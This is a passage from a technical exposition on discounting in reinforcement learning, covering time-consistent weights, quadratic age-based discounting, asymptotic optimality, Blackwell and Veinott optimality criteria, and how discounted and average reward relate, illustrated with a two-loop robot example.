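One direction of the proof is short. If all the remaining weights change by the same factor, the value of every plan changes by that factor too, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later time t₂, with both times still ahead at time k. If it decides at time 1, it prefers to wait for r₂ when

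w(1,t₂)/w(1,t₁) > r₁/r₂

and if it decides at time k, it uses w(k,t₂)/w(k,t₁) instead. If the two ratios of weights differ, the designer of the environment can choose rewards for which r₁/r₂ lies strictly between them. The agent will then plan one thing at time 1 and prefer the other at time k. With κ = 0.2, for instance, the weight of day 31 divided by that of day 30 is 0.972 a month ahead and 0.833 on day 30 itself. The ratio of 100 to 110 is 0.909, which is why those two sums produce a reversal.

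A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights of every pair of dates, so all the weights must change by a single factor. A weight of zero must also stay at zero. At time 1, an agent that gives a date zero weight would give up any reward on that date for a tiny one on a date with positive weight. If it later gave the first date some weight, a large enough reward there would change its mind.

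By this theorem, a designer can also build an agent that keeps to its plans by picking any list of weights for the first step and having the agent use that list for the rest of its life. Fixed-lifetime weights have this form, as do weights that depend on the agent's age. In the two-loop example, a robot that kept its first list of weights would take the short loop once and then actually switch to the long one.

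Strotz's result follows in a few lines. If the weights depend only on delay, let D(d) be the weight of a reward d steps away. At time 1, the rewards at times 2, 3 and 4 have weights D(1), D(2) and D(3). At time 2, the same rewards have weights D(0), D(1) and D(2). Consistency requires a single factor α such that

D(0) = α·D(1), D(1) = α·D(2), D(2) = α·D(3), …

Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α, so D(d) = D(0)·γ^d with γ = 1/α. The sum of the weights is finite only if γ is below 1. A constant discount rate is the only option for a designer who wants the weights to depend only on delay and the agent to keep its plans in every environment.

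### The cost of a small inconsistency

No computer stores weights with perfect precision, so even an agent designed to discount at a constant rate may fail the condition slightly. Lattimore and Hutter show that a slight failure does little harm. They measure the loss by the agent's weights at step 1, as the value of its best plan minus the value of what it will actually do. Let Δ(j,k) be the total difference between the weights at times j and k, added up over all dates from the later of the two onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

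loss ≤ ε + Δ(1,T) + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(T−1,T)

where T is the first step at which the best plan has at most ε of its expected value still to come.

The bound applies, for example, to an agent with γ = 0.9 that ignores everything more than a fixed number of steps ahead. If it counts 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.0005, while the best possible value is about 10. If it counts only ten, the bound is 4.5 and the best possible value is 6.5, so the bound is too weak to be much use. For the agent with the two-step window and no discount, the bound is 4, but no plan can be worth more than 2 to that agent.

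Small differences can also add up. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the reward at the present step and gives the same small weight to every later step until a deadline. It can begin a stream of rewards at any time, and the stream improves very slightly if the agent waits. Because it ignores the present reward, it always prefers to begin at the next step. It therefore starts so late that it collects a single reward instead of nearly one per step. Its loss almost reaches the bound, so no general guarantee could be much stronger.

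### A game between present and future selves

An agent that knows how its weights will change can take its later choices into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step. Each player controls a single action and values future rewards by the weights of its own step. In their example, the player at step 1 gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the first three steps, and the player at step 2 gives weights of 3 to step 2 and 1 to step 3. The first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take a reward of 1 and let the second player choose between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3.

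| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the player at step 1 | Value to the player at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent defers the decision because it expects 9, but it gets 5. A self-aware agent works backwards. It predicts that it will choose the immediate 3 at step 2, so it takes the 4 at step 1, for a value of 8.

A policy of this kind is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that after any history, no single player can do better by choosing differently while the others stick to the policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every environment has at least one, if the set of actions is finite and distant rewards contribute less and less to the total. They cut the game off at later and later dates, solve each finite game backwards and show that some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy for the endless game. The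 agent must know in advance how its weights will change at every step.

There may be several equilibria, and their values can differ. The agent with the two-step window has exactly two, one in which it collects on odd steps and one in which it collects on even steps. Each is stable because if a player due to collect waited instead, the next player would wait too, and the reward would fall outside the first player's window. The player at step 1 does better under the even-step policy, which gives 2/3 instead of 1/2, and it can choose that policy because it moves first.

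The robot's two loops show how much can depend on the choice of equilibrium. Suppose the robot expects to take the short loop on every later lap. Taking the short loop now is then worth 1.01, and taking the long loop first is worth 0.95, so taking the short loop for ever is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the robot predicts its own choices correctly but does no better than before. It could also follow the rule of taking the long loop as long as it has always done so, and the short loop for ever after a single lapse. A lapse would then reduce its value from 1.15 to 1.01, so it never lapses. Lattimore and Hutter remark that how the players would agree on one equilibrium has received surprisingly little study, and they count this problem as another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights.

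## Discounting by the agent's age

An agent that keeps its first list of weights for life gives each date a fixed weight. Step 1,000 counts for the same amount whether the agent considers it at step 1 or at step 999. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proposed such weights in 2002, and he later recommended quadratic ones:

w(k,t) = 1/(t(t+1)), whatever k is

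Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so in the sum from step k onwards everything cancels except 1/k. The normalised value is therefore

V(k) = k · [ r(k)/(k(k+1)) + r(k+1)/((k+1)(k+2)) + … ]

The agent therefore keeps to its plans, but it gives relatively more weight to the future as it ages, because the weights fall more slowly at later steps. The next step has a third of the present step's weight at step 1 and 98 per cent of it at step 100.

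### A horizon that grows with age

Quadratic weights from step k+h onwards add up to 1/(k+h), which is half of 1/k when h = k, so the effective horizon is exactly the agent's age. Hutter compares this with other schemes, including power weights, 1/t^β, and near-harmonic weights, 1/(t·(ln t)²), which fall so slowly that their sum only just converges.

| Weights | Effective horizon | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
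|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, γ = 0.99 | Constant | 69 | 69 |
| Fixed lifetime of 2,000 steps | Half the remaining life | About 950 | About 500 |
| Power, β = 3 | About 0.41 times the age | About 41 | About 414 |
| Quadratic | The age | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, β = 1.5 | About 3 times the age | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | About the square of the age | About 10,000 | About 1 million |

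The point at which half of the weight remains understates how far ahead an age-based agent looks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon for any remaining fraction of the weight. With γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of an agent's weight falls on the next 459 steps. With quadratic weights, the same share is spread over a number of steps equal to 99 times the agent's age.

Hutter prefers quadratic weights because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, such as a lifetime or a discount factor. He adds that people aged k years seldom plan for more than about the next k years. The comparison suits a 20-year-old better than an 80-year-old, whose plans probably depend more on how many years they have left.

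### Which loop the robot takes

The table gives the weighted sums for the two-loop example, without dividing by the total weight.

| Plan | From step 1 | From step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Short loop once, then the long loop for ever | 0.346 | 0.171 |
| Long loop for ever | 0.307 | 0.179 |
| Short loop for ever | 0.288 | 0.122 |

At step 1, the robot prefers to begin with the short loop. The reward of 5 at step 5 has a weight of 1/30 and contributes 0.167, and the long loops that follow contribute 0.179. If the robot began with the long loop, the first reward would contribute 0.182, but all later rewards would add only 0.125.

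When the robot returns to the start, its next step is step 6, and the long loop is now worth more than the short one. This remains true on every later lap. Unlike the robot with hyperbolic weights, this one carries out its plan to switch. Because it took the short loop once, it collects 5 less reward than a robot that takes the long loop from the start.

The same pattern appears with longer loops. If the loops take 110 and 220 steps, a robot with γ = 0.99 takes the short one for ever. A robot with quadratic weights takes the short loop once, reaching an age of 110 steps, and then takes the long loop for ever. Lengthening both loops in proportion never makes this robot stay on the short one for ever.

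Its normalised value also rises with age, from 0.35 at step 1 to 1.07 at step 6 and 1.91 at step 96. It approaches 2, the gain of the long loop.

### Why a growing horizon helps learning

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its value approaches that of the best policy for an agent that knew the environment from the start. The values have to be normalised, since otherwise every policy's value would shrink to zero as the agent ages and every policy would meet the definition.

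Some classes have no self-optimising policy. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to 0 for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. No policy can do well in both possible worlds, because the agent can't correct a wrong choice.

Where a self-optimising policy does exist, Hutter proves that the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value under the agent's beliefs, is self-optimising too. The proof compares it with a policy already known to succeed:

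1. Suppose that the known policy falls short of the best possible value by 0.01, averaged over the environments according to the agent's beliefs.
2. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is also at most 0.01.
3. If the agent gives the true environment a probability of 0.2, the shortfall there is at most 0.01/0.2, or 0.05.
4. With probability 1, the agent's belief in the true environment never sinks towards zero. As the average shortfall shrinks to nothing, so does the shortfall in the true environment.

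The agent therefore doesn't need a separate rule for exploration, provided that some successful policy exists. Hutter shows that one exists for ergodic MDPs if the ratio of each weight to the one before approaches 1 as the agent ages. He defines an MDP as ergodic if some policy visits every state again and again. The successful policy acts at random for a while, estimates the probabilities and then follows the best policy for those estimates.

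Under quadratic weights, an experiment of 1,000 steps takes up half the total weight for an agent at step 1,000, but only 0.1 per cent for an agent at step 999,000. With γ = 0.99, the same experiment always takes up more than 99.9 per cent.

This helps the gambler who was stuck on machine A at γ = 0.99, when it paid with probability 0.95. Testing machine B lowers his expected reward by 0.85 at that step and raises it by 0.005 at each later step. If he delays the test by one step, he gains 0.85 times the drop in weight between the two steps and loses 0.005 times the weight of the second. Under quadratic weights, the drop from step k to the next is 2/k of the next step's weight. Waiting is therefore better as long as 1.7/k is more than 0.005, which is true until step 340. He then tests B and uses the better machine from then on.

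With γ = 0.99, the drop is always about 1 per cent of the next step's weight, so the agent always gains more than it loses by waiting.

A constant-rate agent can avoid this trap if its designer makes it explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that several simple exploration rules, such as occasionally taking a random action, are enough to approach optimal behaviour in MDPs. The fixed horizon fails when the agent explores only as much as its own discounted reward justifies.

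### Why it can also hinder learning

Outside MDPs, the advantage can be reversed. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. A self-optimising policy must do well after any history, including one from a different policy. The paper uses a weaker requirement that covers only the histories a policy produces itself. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value from the current time onwards approaches the best possible value, and weakly so if its average shortfall over its life so far approaches zero. Under the weak version, an agent can keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as the share of its time they take up approaches zero.

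Lattimore and Hutter show that a weakly optimal policy exists for a constant discount rate, but that no deterministic one exists for quadratic weights, the scheme Hutter had recommended. Their proof uses an agent that can go up for a reward of 1/2 or down for 1/4:

1. In this environment, going up is always best. If the agent kept going down for stretches that began at some step t and lasted until step 2t, its average shortfall would never settle at zero. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making such stretches after some step T.
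2. In a second environment, everything is the same except that one such stretch after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for going down at every later step.
3. The agent never makes the stretch, so it can't tell the two environments apart and never gets more than 1/2. If it went down throughout, its value would be at least 5/8, even counting the poor rewards before the unlocking.

The argument fails for a constant-rate agent partly because its weights set a lower standard. By step 1 million, the hidden reward is a million steps away, and with γ = 0.99 even an agent that knew about it would go up. The agent only has to explore for somewhat longer than its fixed horizon to find every reward that matters to it. Lattimore and Hutter's agent begins a burst of random actions at step t with probability 1/t and continues for about log t steps. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but they occupy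 only about a hundred of the first million steps.

An agent that acts partly at random can meet another standard whatever its horizon, which is that its expected shortfall approaches zero over time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves this for an agent that draws a possible environment at random according to its beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The result holds whenever the true environment belongs to the countable class the agent considers.

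This result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because a small expected shortfall at each date allows long failures, provided they become improbable. For example, an agent might explore throughout the nth doubling of its age with probability 1/n, independently each time. The probability that it is exploring at a given date falls to zero as it ages. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent explores during infinitely many doublings, each as long as its whole life until then.

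For the same reason, Leike and colleagues can guarantee that regret per step goes to zero only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. They also require that the agent can recover from past mistakes, meaning that their effect on its value fades with time.

The two loops show why this second condition favours a growing horizon. If two robots are each one step from returning to the start, and one is about to collect 20 and the other 5, they will be in the same position after that step. Their normalised values therefore differ by 15 times the current step's share of the remaining weight. This difference is 1.5 at any age with γ = 0.9, but with quadratic weights it is 15/(k+1), which falls to 0.015 by step 999.

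As a compromise, Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t. These give an effective horizon of about 14 steps at step 100 and 139 at step 10,000. The horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age.

Cohen and colleagues achieved the strong version with an agent called Inq. At each step, Inq considers exploratory plans of every length, each chosen to maximise expected information, and follows one with a probability that falls as the expected information falls. With probability 1, its value approaches the best possible value in any environment with computable probabilities. The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the number of steps needed to cover any given share of the weight below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, has a fixed upper limit. Constant-rate weights satisfy this condition, but quadratic weights don't.

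None of these guarantees protects an agent from irreversible harm. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent stuck forever in a terrible state counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, in case it contains something valuable.

### The cost of a birth date

Age-based weights need no time scale, but they need a date on which the agent's life began. A new robot and one that has already completed a short loop can choose different loops, even from the same starting point with the same layout and knowledge. The robot takes the short loop first every morning if its owner resets the clock every night, but never takes it if the designer starts the clock at step 6.

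The designer therefore still chooses a time scale by setting the clock's starting number, which determines how patient the agent is at first. An agent whose clock starts at 1,000 begins with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The choice matters less as the agent gets older, whereas the effect of γ does not fade.

There is also a cost in computation. The best policy may depend on the date as well as the state, so the theorem that a constant-rate agent needs only one action per state no longer applies. Adding the date to the state restores a recursive equation:

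V*(s,k) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s,a)/(k+1) + (k/(k+1)) · (expected V* of the next state at step k+1) ]

The factor k/(k+1) replaces γ and moves towards 1 as the agent ages. The equation also links each date to the next, so the agent must find infinitely many values instead of one per state. It can approximate them by guessing the values at a distant date and working backwards. Over n steps, the factors multiply to k/(k+n), so an error in the guess shrinks far more slowly than under a constant rate. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its original size takes 99 steps for an agent at step 1 and 99,000 for an agent at step 1,000. With a constant γ of 0.99, it takes 459 steps at any age.

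An agent learning from experience never encounters the same combination of state and date twice. It can still learn the environment's rewards and transition probabilities from repeated visits to a state, since in an MDP these don't depend on the date. But it can't estimate the state's present value by simply averaging the returns that followed earlier visits, because it was younger then and weighted the future differently.

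## Whether a very patient discounter and an average maximiser choose alike

A robot that maximises its long-run average reward takes the long loop, and so does a robot that discounts at a constant rate if γ is above about 0.803. In every MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold discount factor above which the discounter always chooses a policy with the highest possible gain. An average maximiser may not choose the discounter's policy, however, because it can be indifferent between policies that every discounter would rank. The threshold can also be too close to 1 to be useful.

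### Splitting a discounted value into gain and bias

Take a policy that looks only at the present state, and let r(t) be its expected reward at step t, starting from state s. Adding and subtracting the gain g at every step splits the discounted value into two sums:

V(s) = [ g + γ·g + γ²·g + … ] + [ (r(1) − g) + γ·(r(2) − g) + γ²·(r(3) − g) + … ]

The first bracket equals g/(1−γ). The second is the sum that defines the bias, except that later terms count for less. As γ approaches 1, this bracket approaches the bias b(s), even on the robot's loops, where the undiscounted running total never settles. Therefore

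V(s) = g/(1−γ) + b(s) + (terms that vanish as γ approaches 1)

In the two-loop example, measured from the start state, the short loop has a gain of 1 and a bias of −2, and the long loop has a gain of 2 and a bias of −9.

| γ | Short loop, gain term plus bias | Short loop, exact value | Long loop, gain term plus bias | Long loop, exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8.01 | 20 − 9 = 11 | 11.90 |
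| 0.99 | 100 − 2 = 98 | 98.00 | 200 − 9 = 191 | 191.08 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 − 2 = 998 | 998.00 | 2,000 − 9 = 1,991 | 1,991.01 |

The long loop has the worse bias because its reward comes later. That disadvantage stays at 7, while its advantage in gain is worth 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Under this approximation, the long loop is better when 1/(1−γ) exceeds 7, which means when γ is above 0.857. The true threshold is lower, at 0.803, because the neglected terms still matter at such values of γ.

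Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ gives the normalised value, which approaches g as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross point out that the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state also approaches the long-run share.

### Blackwell's theorem

The expansion describes one policy at a time, so it doesn't show whether the best policy stops changing as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which runs as follows.

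1. The values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations, one for each state, in which γ appears as a coefficient. Cramer's rule solves such equations by dividing one determinant by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so every value is a ratio of two polynomials.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials. Its numerator is either 0 for every γ or has finitely many roots. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the two policies can therefore swap places only finitely often.
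3. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. There are only finitely many swaps in total, and after the last one the ranking never changes.
4. Pick any γ beyond the last swap. By the Bellman equation, one of these policies is best from every state, and it must remain best for every higher γ below 1.

In the two-loop example, the long loop's value minus the short loop's is

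5γ⁴·(3γ⁵ − 1) / (1 − γ¹⁰)

which changes sign only at γ⁵ = 1/3. Kaelbling and colleagues' example with three actions has two swaps. The action that leads to 2 per step is best up to γ = 0.585, the one that leads to 10 per step is best from there to 0.909, and the one that leads to 11 per step is best from 0.909 to 1.

A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest gain. For every γ close enough to 1, its discounted value is at least as high as that of any other policy. Multiplying both values by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 turns them into gains without reversing the inequality. Policies that use the whole history can't have a higher gain either, since in a finite MDP the highest gain is achieved by a policy that depends only on the current state.

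The converse fails in an example that Schneckenreither adapts from Mahadevan. An agent chooses between two two-step loops, the first giving rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the second 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both have a gain of 1, so an agent that considers only the average may take either. The first loop's discounted value is higher by 2/(1+γ) for every γ, so every discounter takes it. As γ approaches 1, this difference approaches 1, which is the difference between the loops' biases of 0.5 and −0.5.

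### Veinott's ladder of criteria

Breaking ties by bias removes this disagreement, but policies can tie on bias too. The vanishing part of the expansion consists of a constant times (1−γ), another constant times (1−γ)², and so on. When γ is close enough to 1, the first term on which two policies differ outweighs all the later ones, so the policy with the larger value of that term is better.

In 1969 Veinott turned these comparisons into a ladder of criteria, numbered from d = −1 upwards. A policy satisfies criterion d if, from every state and against every rival,

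(its discounted value − the rival's) / (1−γ)^d

doesn't fall below 0 in the limit as γ approaches 1. With d = −1, the expression approaches the difference in gain, so the criterion requires the highest gain. With d = 0, the policy must also have the highest bias among policies with that gain. Each further criterion breaks ties that the earlier ones leave.

The table lists pairs of reward streams, and each pair takes a higher criterion to separate than the pair before it. In the last three rows, all rewards after those shown are 0.

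| Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in discounted value | First criterion that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) | d = −1 (gain) |
| 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | d = 0 (bias) |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 2(1−γ) | d = 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | (1−γ)² | d = 2 |

The streams in the last row have the same total reward and the same average time of reward. A discounter still prefers 1, 0, 1, because moving one unit of reward a step earlier gains slightly more than moving another a step later loses.

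A policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is d-sensitive optimal for every d. According to *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), an MDP with n states never requires a check beyond d = n−2. If the MDP is deterministic and its rewards have a fixed maximum size, the paper shows that checking a number of criteria proportional to √n is enough.

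The higher criteria distinguish between policies whose discounted values are almost the same. At γ = 0.999, the streams in the third row differ in discounted value by 0.002 and those in the fourth by 0.000001. An owner who wants a good long-run average loses very little by stopping at bias optimality.

A learning agent can still confuse values this close, such as the 100.502 and 100.482 in Schneckenreither's example. These are the values of the first steps of his two loops if the agent takes the better loop on every later lap. The gain contributes 100 to each value and the bias contributes 0.5, so they differ only in the small remainder. His algorithm learns the gain separately, subtracts it, and learns what is left under two discount factors. With a factor of 0.999, it estimates 0.493 and 0.492, which are nearly tied because the biases are equal. With a factor of 0.8, it estimates 0.555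 and 0.145, and the agent takes the earlier reward. Schneckenreither calls the method near-Blackwell-optimal. He claims that it finds the policies with the best bias in any MDP, but a designer has to tune it to the problem to obtain Blackwell optimality.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

Allamigeon and colleagues define the Blackwell threshold as the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy for the discounted problem is Blackwell optimal. A designer who knew this threshold could choose any discount factor above it, solve the discounted problem, and be sure that the resulting policy earns the highest long-run average reward.

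The number of states alone can't determine how high γ must be. Suppose an agent can take either a single reward of 1 now or a reward of δ at every step from now on. The steady stream is worth δ/(1−γ), so the discounter takes it only if γ is above 1−δ. Three states are enough for this choice, and the threshold approaches 1 as δ approaches 0.

Allamigeon and colleagues therefore assume that all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and that all probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. They state their results for the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which is close to 1−γ when γ is close to 1. At the threshold,

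ρ ≥ 1 / [ 4·W·M^(n−1)·C ]

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects, rounding the half down. The same bound holds for games in which two opponents take turns and see everything.

The proof compares a policy only with rivals that differ from it in a single state. The sign of each comparison depends on a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients, none larger than H = 2·W·M^(n−1)·C in absolute value. An argument that goes back to Cauchy shows that such a polynomial has no root between 0 and 1/(2H). After dividing out any factors of ρ, its constant term is a nonzero whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1. If ρ is below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to at most H·(ρ + ρ² + …), which is less than 2Hρ and hence less than 1. They can't cancel the constant term, so no two of the compared policies change order in that range.

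For the robot's two loops, n is 14 and M is 1. Dividing both rewards by 5 makes W equal to 4 without changing the robot's choices. C is 6,435, so the bound on ρ is 1/102,960, and any γ above 0.999991 is safe. The true threshold is 0.803, so this guarantee is far stricter than necessary.

Other MDPs do need such patience. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that amounts to a game of chance. With 11 states and fair coins, the agent can stand still for a reward of 0 or pay 1 for an attempt to toss ten heads in a row. A tail at any point sends it back to the start. If it succeeds, it receives 1 at every step for ever. An average maximiser keeps paying for attempts, because it is certain to succeed eventually and its gain is then 1. A discounter pays only if

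(1/1,024) · γ¹⁰/(1−γ) > 1

which requires γ to be above about 0.99903. Each extra state adds another toss and roughly halves the interest rate at the threshold. With 21 states, γ must be above 0.999999, and a discounter with any lower γ stands still for ever.

In general, this construction has a threshold with

ρ ≤ 1 / [ (2W−1)·M^(n−1) ]

Both bounds contain the factor M^(n−1), so the threshold depends on the probabilities in the same way in each. They differ mainly by the factor C, which nearly doubles with each added state, and nobody knows whether any MDP has a threshold as close to 1 as the upper bound allows. With fair coins, the worst-case value of 1/ρ grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ and at most about as fast as 4ⁿ.

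Without randomness, M is 1 and the coin game is impossible. A loop can still have a high threshold, because its designer can use the coefficients of any polynomial as its rewards. A loop that costs 9 at the first step and pays 10 at the second is better than standing still only if 10γ − 9 is positive, or γ is above 0.9. Using longer loops built in this way, Allamigeon and colleagues find deterministic MDPs, for infinitely many values of n, in which 1/ρ exceeds W·exp(c·(n·log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c. With W fixed, their upper bound is of the order exp(c·√n·log n), with a different c. The worst case therefore grows faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential. (The paper's introduction gives this upper bound without limiting it to deterministic problems, but the coin game eventually exceeds it.)

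A discounter needs much less patience in a deterministic MDP if the designer cares only about gain. The bound on 1/ρ is then 4W times the number of ways to choose 3 of n+1 objects, which grows only as the cube of n. For the robot, the bound is 7,280, so any γ above 0.99987 ensures the best average. In large deterministic problems, the extreme thresholds must therefore come from policies that tie on gain and differ on a higher optimality criterion.

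A safe γ is of little use if the resulting problem is too hard to solve. Allamigeon and colleagues cite guarantees for discounted games whose bounds grow as γ approaches 1, roughly as 1/(1−γ) for the number of rounds of policy iteration and roughly as 1/(1−γ)³ for the resources some learning methods need. In 2021, Zhang and Ross reported that the leading deep learning algorithms typically failed when γ was too close to 1.

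Worst cases may nevertheless be rare. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study two-player deterministic games, for which every known non-random algorithm can take exponential time. They prove that if a little random noise is added to the rewards, variants of policy iteration take polynomial time on average, for both discounted and average reward. This suggests that the hardest deterministic cases depend on finely balanced rewards. The result is less reassuring when transitions are random, because an earlier result they cite rules out a similar guarantee for policy iteration in MDPs.

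### An exact link at every discount factor

Discounted and average reward are also linked at any fixed γ, without taking a limit, if one changes the environment so that after each step the process restarts from its starting state with probability 1−γ and otherwise continues as before. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) use this construction in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*.

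The restarts divide the agent's life into independent runs. A run is still going t steps after it began with probability γ^t, so the reward at that point contributes γ^t times its expected size. The expected total for a run is therefore the discounted value V(start). The expected length of a run is 1/(1−γ). Over many runs, the average reward per step approaches the expected total divided by the expected length:

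average reward with restarts = (1−γ)·V(start)

The right-hand side is the normalised discounted value. If someone carries the robot back to the start with probability 0.1 after each step, the robot averages about 0.80 per step on the short loop and 1.19 on the long one. If the probability is 0.3, the averages are 0.43 and 0.25, and the short loop is better because the robot seldom finishes the long one. A discounter with γ = 0.7 therefore makes the same choice as an average maximiser who is sent back to the start with probability 0.3 after each step.

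The construction also gives us another way to interpret the constant risk of death. If an owner replaces each robot that dies with a new one at the start, the discounted value for a single robot determines the average income from the whole series of robots. But this relation holds only for values from the starting state, so an average maximiser in the restarted world has no reason to act well in states it never reaches from there.

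Pla and colleagues consider an agent that can see in advance which states its next few actions would lead to. If it sees at least two steps ahead, finding the best discounted plan is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Because the restarts turn the discounted problem into an average-reward one, they can use the equality to show that planning for the average is NP-hard too.

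### Risk-sensitive agents and infinite problems

Blackwell's theorem concerns agents that maximise an expected sum. A cautious agent may instead rank policies by

(1/θ) · ln( expected value of e^(θS) )

where S is its total reward and θ is a negative number. The further θ is below 0, the more the agent dislikes risk. Pitera and Stettner explain why the theorem fails in its usual form for such agents. Discounting shrinks later gambles, and a cautious agent minds a small gamble proportionally less than a large one. Its best action in a given state can therefore change as time passes, which leaves infinitely many policies to compare.

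Suppose that θ is −0.2 and that at each step the agent can take a sure reward of 4 or toss a coin for 10 or 0. Without discounting, the coin toss is worth only 2.83 to the agent, so it takes the 4. With γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks the stakes at step 10 to 39 per cent of their full size. The coin toss is now worth 1.57 and the sure reward 1.55, so the agent tosses the coin from then on. With γ = 0.99, it switches at step 90. An agent that maximises the long-run average version of the criterion always takes the 4. However close γ is to 1, the discounter eventually switches to the coin toss, so its long-run score is 2.83 per step instead of 4.

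A weaker form of the theorem still holds. Pitera and Stettner report that each step has a threshold for γ. When γ is above that threshold, the rule that the discounter follows at that step would maximise the long-run criterion if the agent followed it at every step. In the coin example, the rule at step 10 is to take the 4 when γ is above about 0.906. They state the result for finite MDPs in which every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, and add that much weaker conditions are enough.

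With infinitely many states, even an agent that is indifferent to risk may have no Blackwell optimal policy. In Hutter's wait-or-collect example, the reward at step k is (k−1)/k, and a discounter collects it as soon as

(k−1)/k ≥ γ·k/(k+1)

or, after rearranging, when k is at least 1/√(1−γ). It collects at step 10 with γ = 0.99 and at step 100 with γ = 0.9999. Each of these plans is best only over a limited range of discount factors, and there are infinitely many such ranges between any γ and 1. The best policy never settles.

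Every policy in that example has a gain of 0, so the discounter doesn't fall short on average reward. It does if the agent keeps receiving the same reward at every step after it first collects. The comparison between collecting and waiting is the same as before, so a discounter with γ = 0.99 still stops waiting at step 10 and averages 0.9, although it could have averaged 0.99 by waiting until step 100. A more patient discounter waits longer, but for every γ below 1, another policy has a higher gain.

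## Whether discounted and average reward agree in any environment

Blackwell's theorem covers only finite MDPs. An environment that depends on the whole history may have no best policy, but we can still ask whether the discounted value of a single policy's rewards equals their long-run average. This question has two versions. In one, the agent stays at step 1 and its discount factor γ approaches 1. In the other, the discount weights stay fixed and the agent's current time step grows without bound.

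A stream that alternates between 1 and 0 has an average of 1/2. At step 1, its normalised value under a constant rate is

(1−γ)·(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ)

which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. But an agent that keeps γ = 0.9 for life has a value of 1/(1+γ), or 0.526, whenever the next reward is 1, and γ/(1+γ), or 0.474, whenever the next reward is 0. The value swings between these two numbers however old the agent gets, so it has no limit that could equal the average.

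### Letting γ approach 1

Let U(n) be the average of the first n rewards. The discounted value at step 1 is a mixture of these averages:

V(1) = (1−γ)² · [ U(1) + 2γ·U(2) + 3γ²·U(3) + … ]

This holds because the reward at step t is part of n·U(n) for every n from t onwards. Its total weight on the right-hand side is therefore (1−γ)²·(γ^(t−1) + γ^t + …), which equals (1−γ)·γ^(t−1), its usual normalised weight.

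The weights on the averages add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the total weight on the first thousand averages, or on any fixed number of them, shrinks to 0. If the averages settle at some number, the discounted value must therefore approach the same number. Such results are called Abelian theorems, after Niels Henrik Abel, who proved a similar theorem about infinite series.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the converse for bounded rewards in 1914. If the discounted value approaches a number as γ approaches 1, the average converges to that number too. This direction is harder because a mixture of averages could converge while the averages kept oscillating. Jovan Karamata found a short proof in 1930. He added and subtracted the weights of several discounters, with factors γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Such a combination can approximate a fixed lifetime as closely as one likes, with equal weights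 up to step n and almost none afterwards. The normalised values of all these discounters approach the same number, so the average over the lifetime does too.

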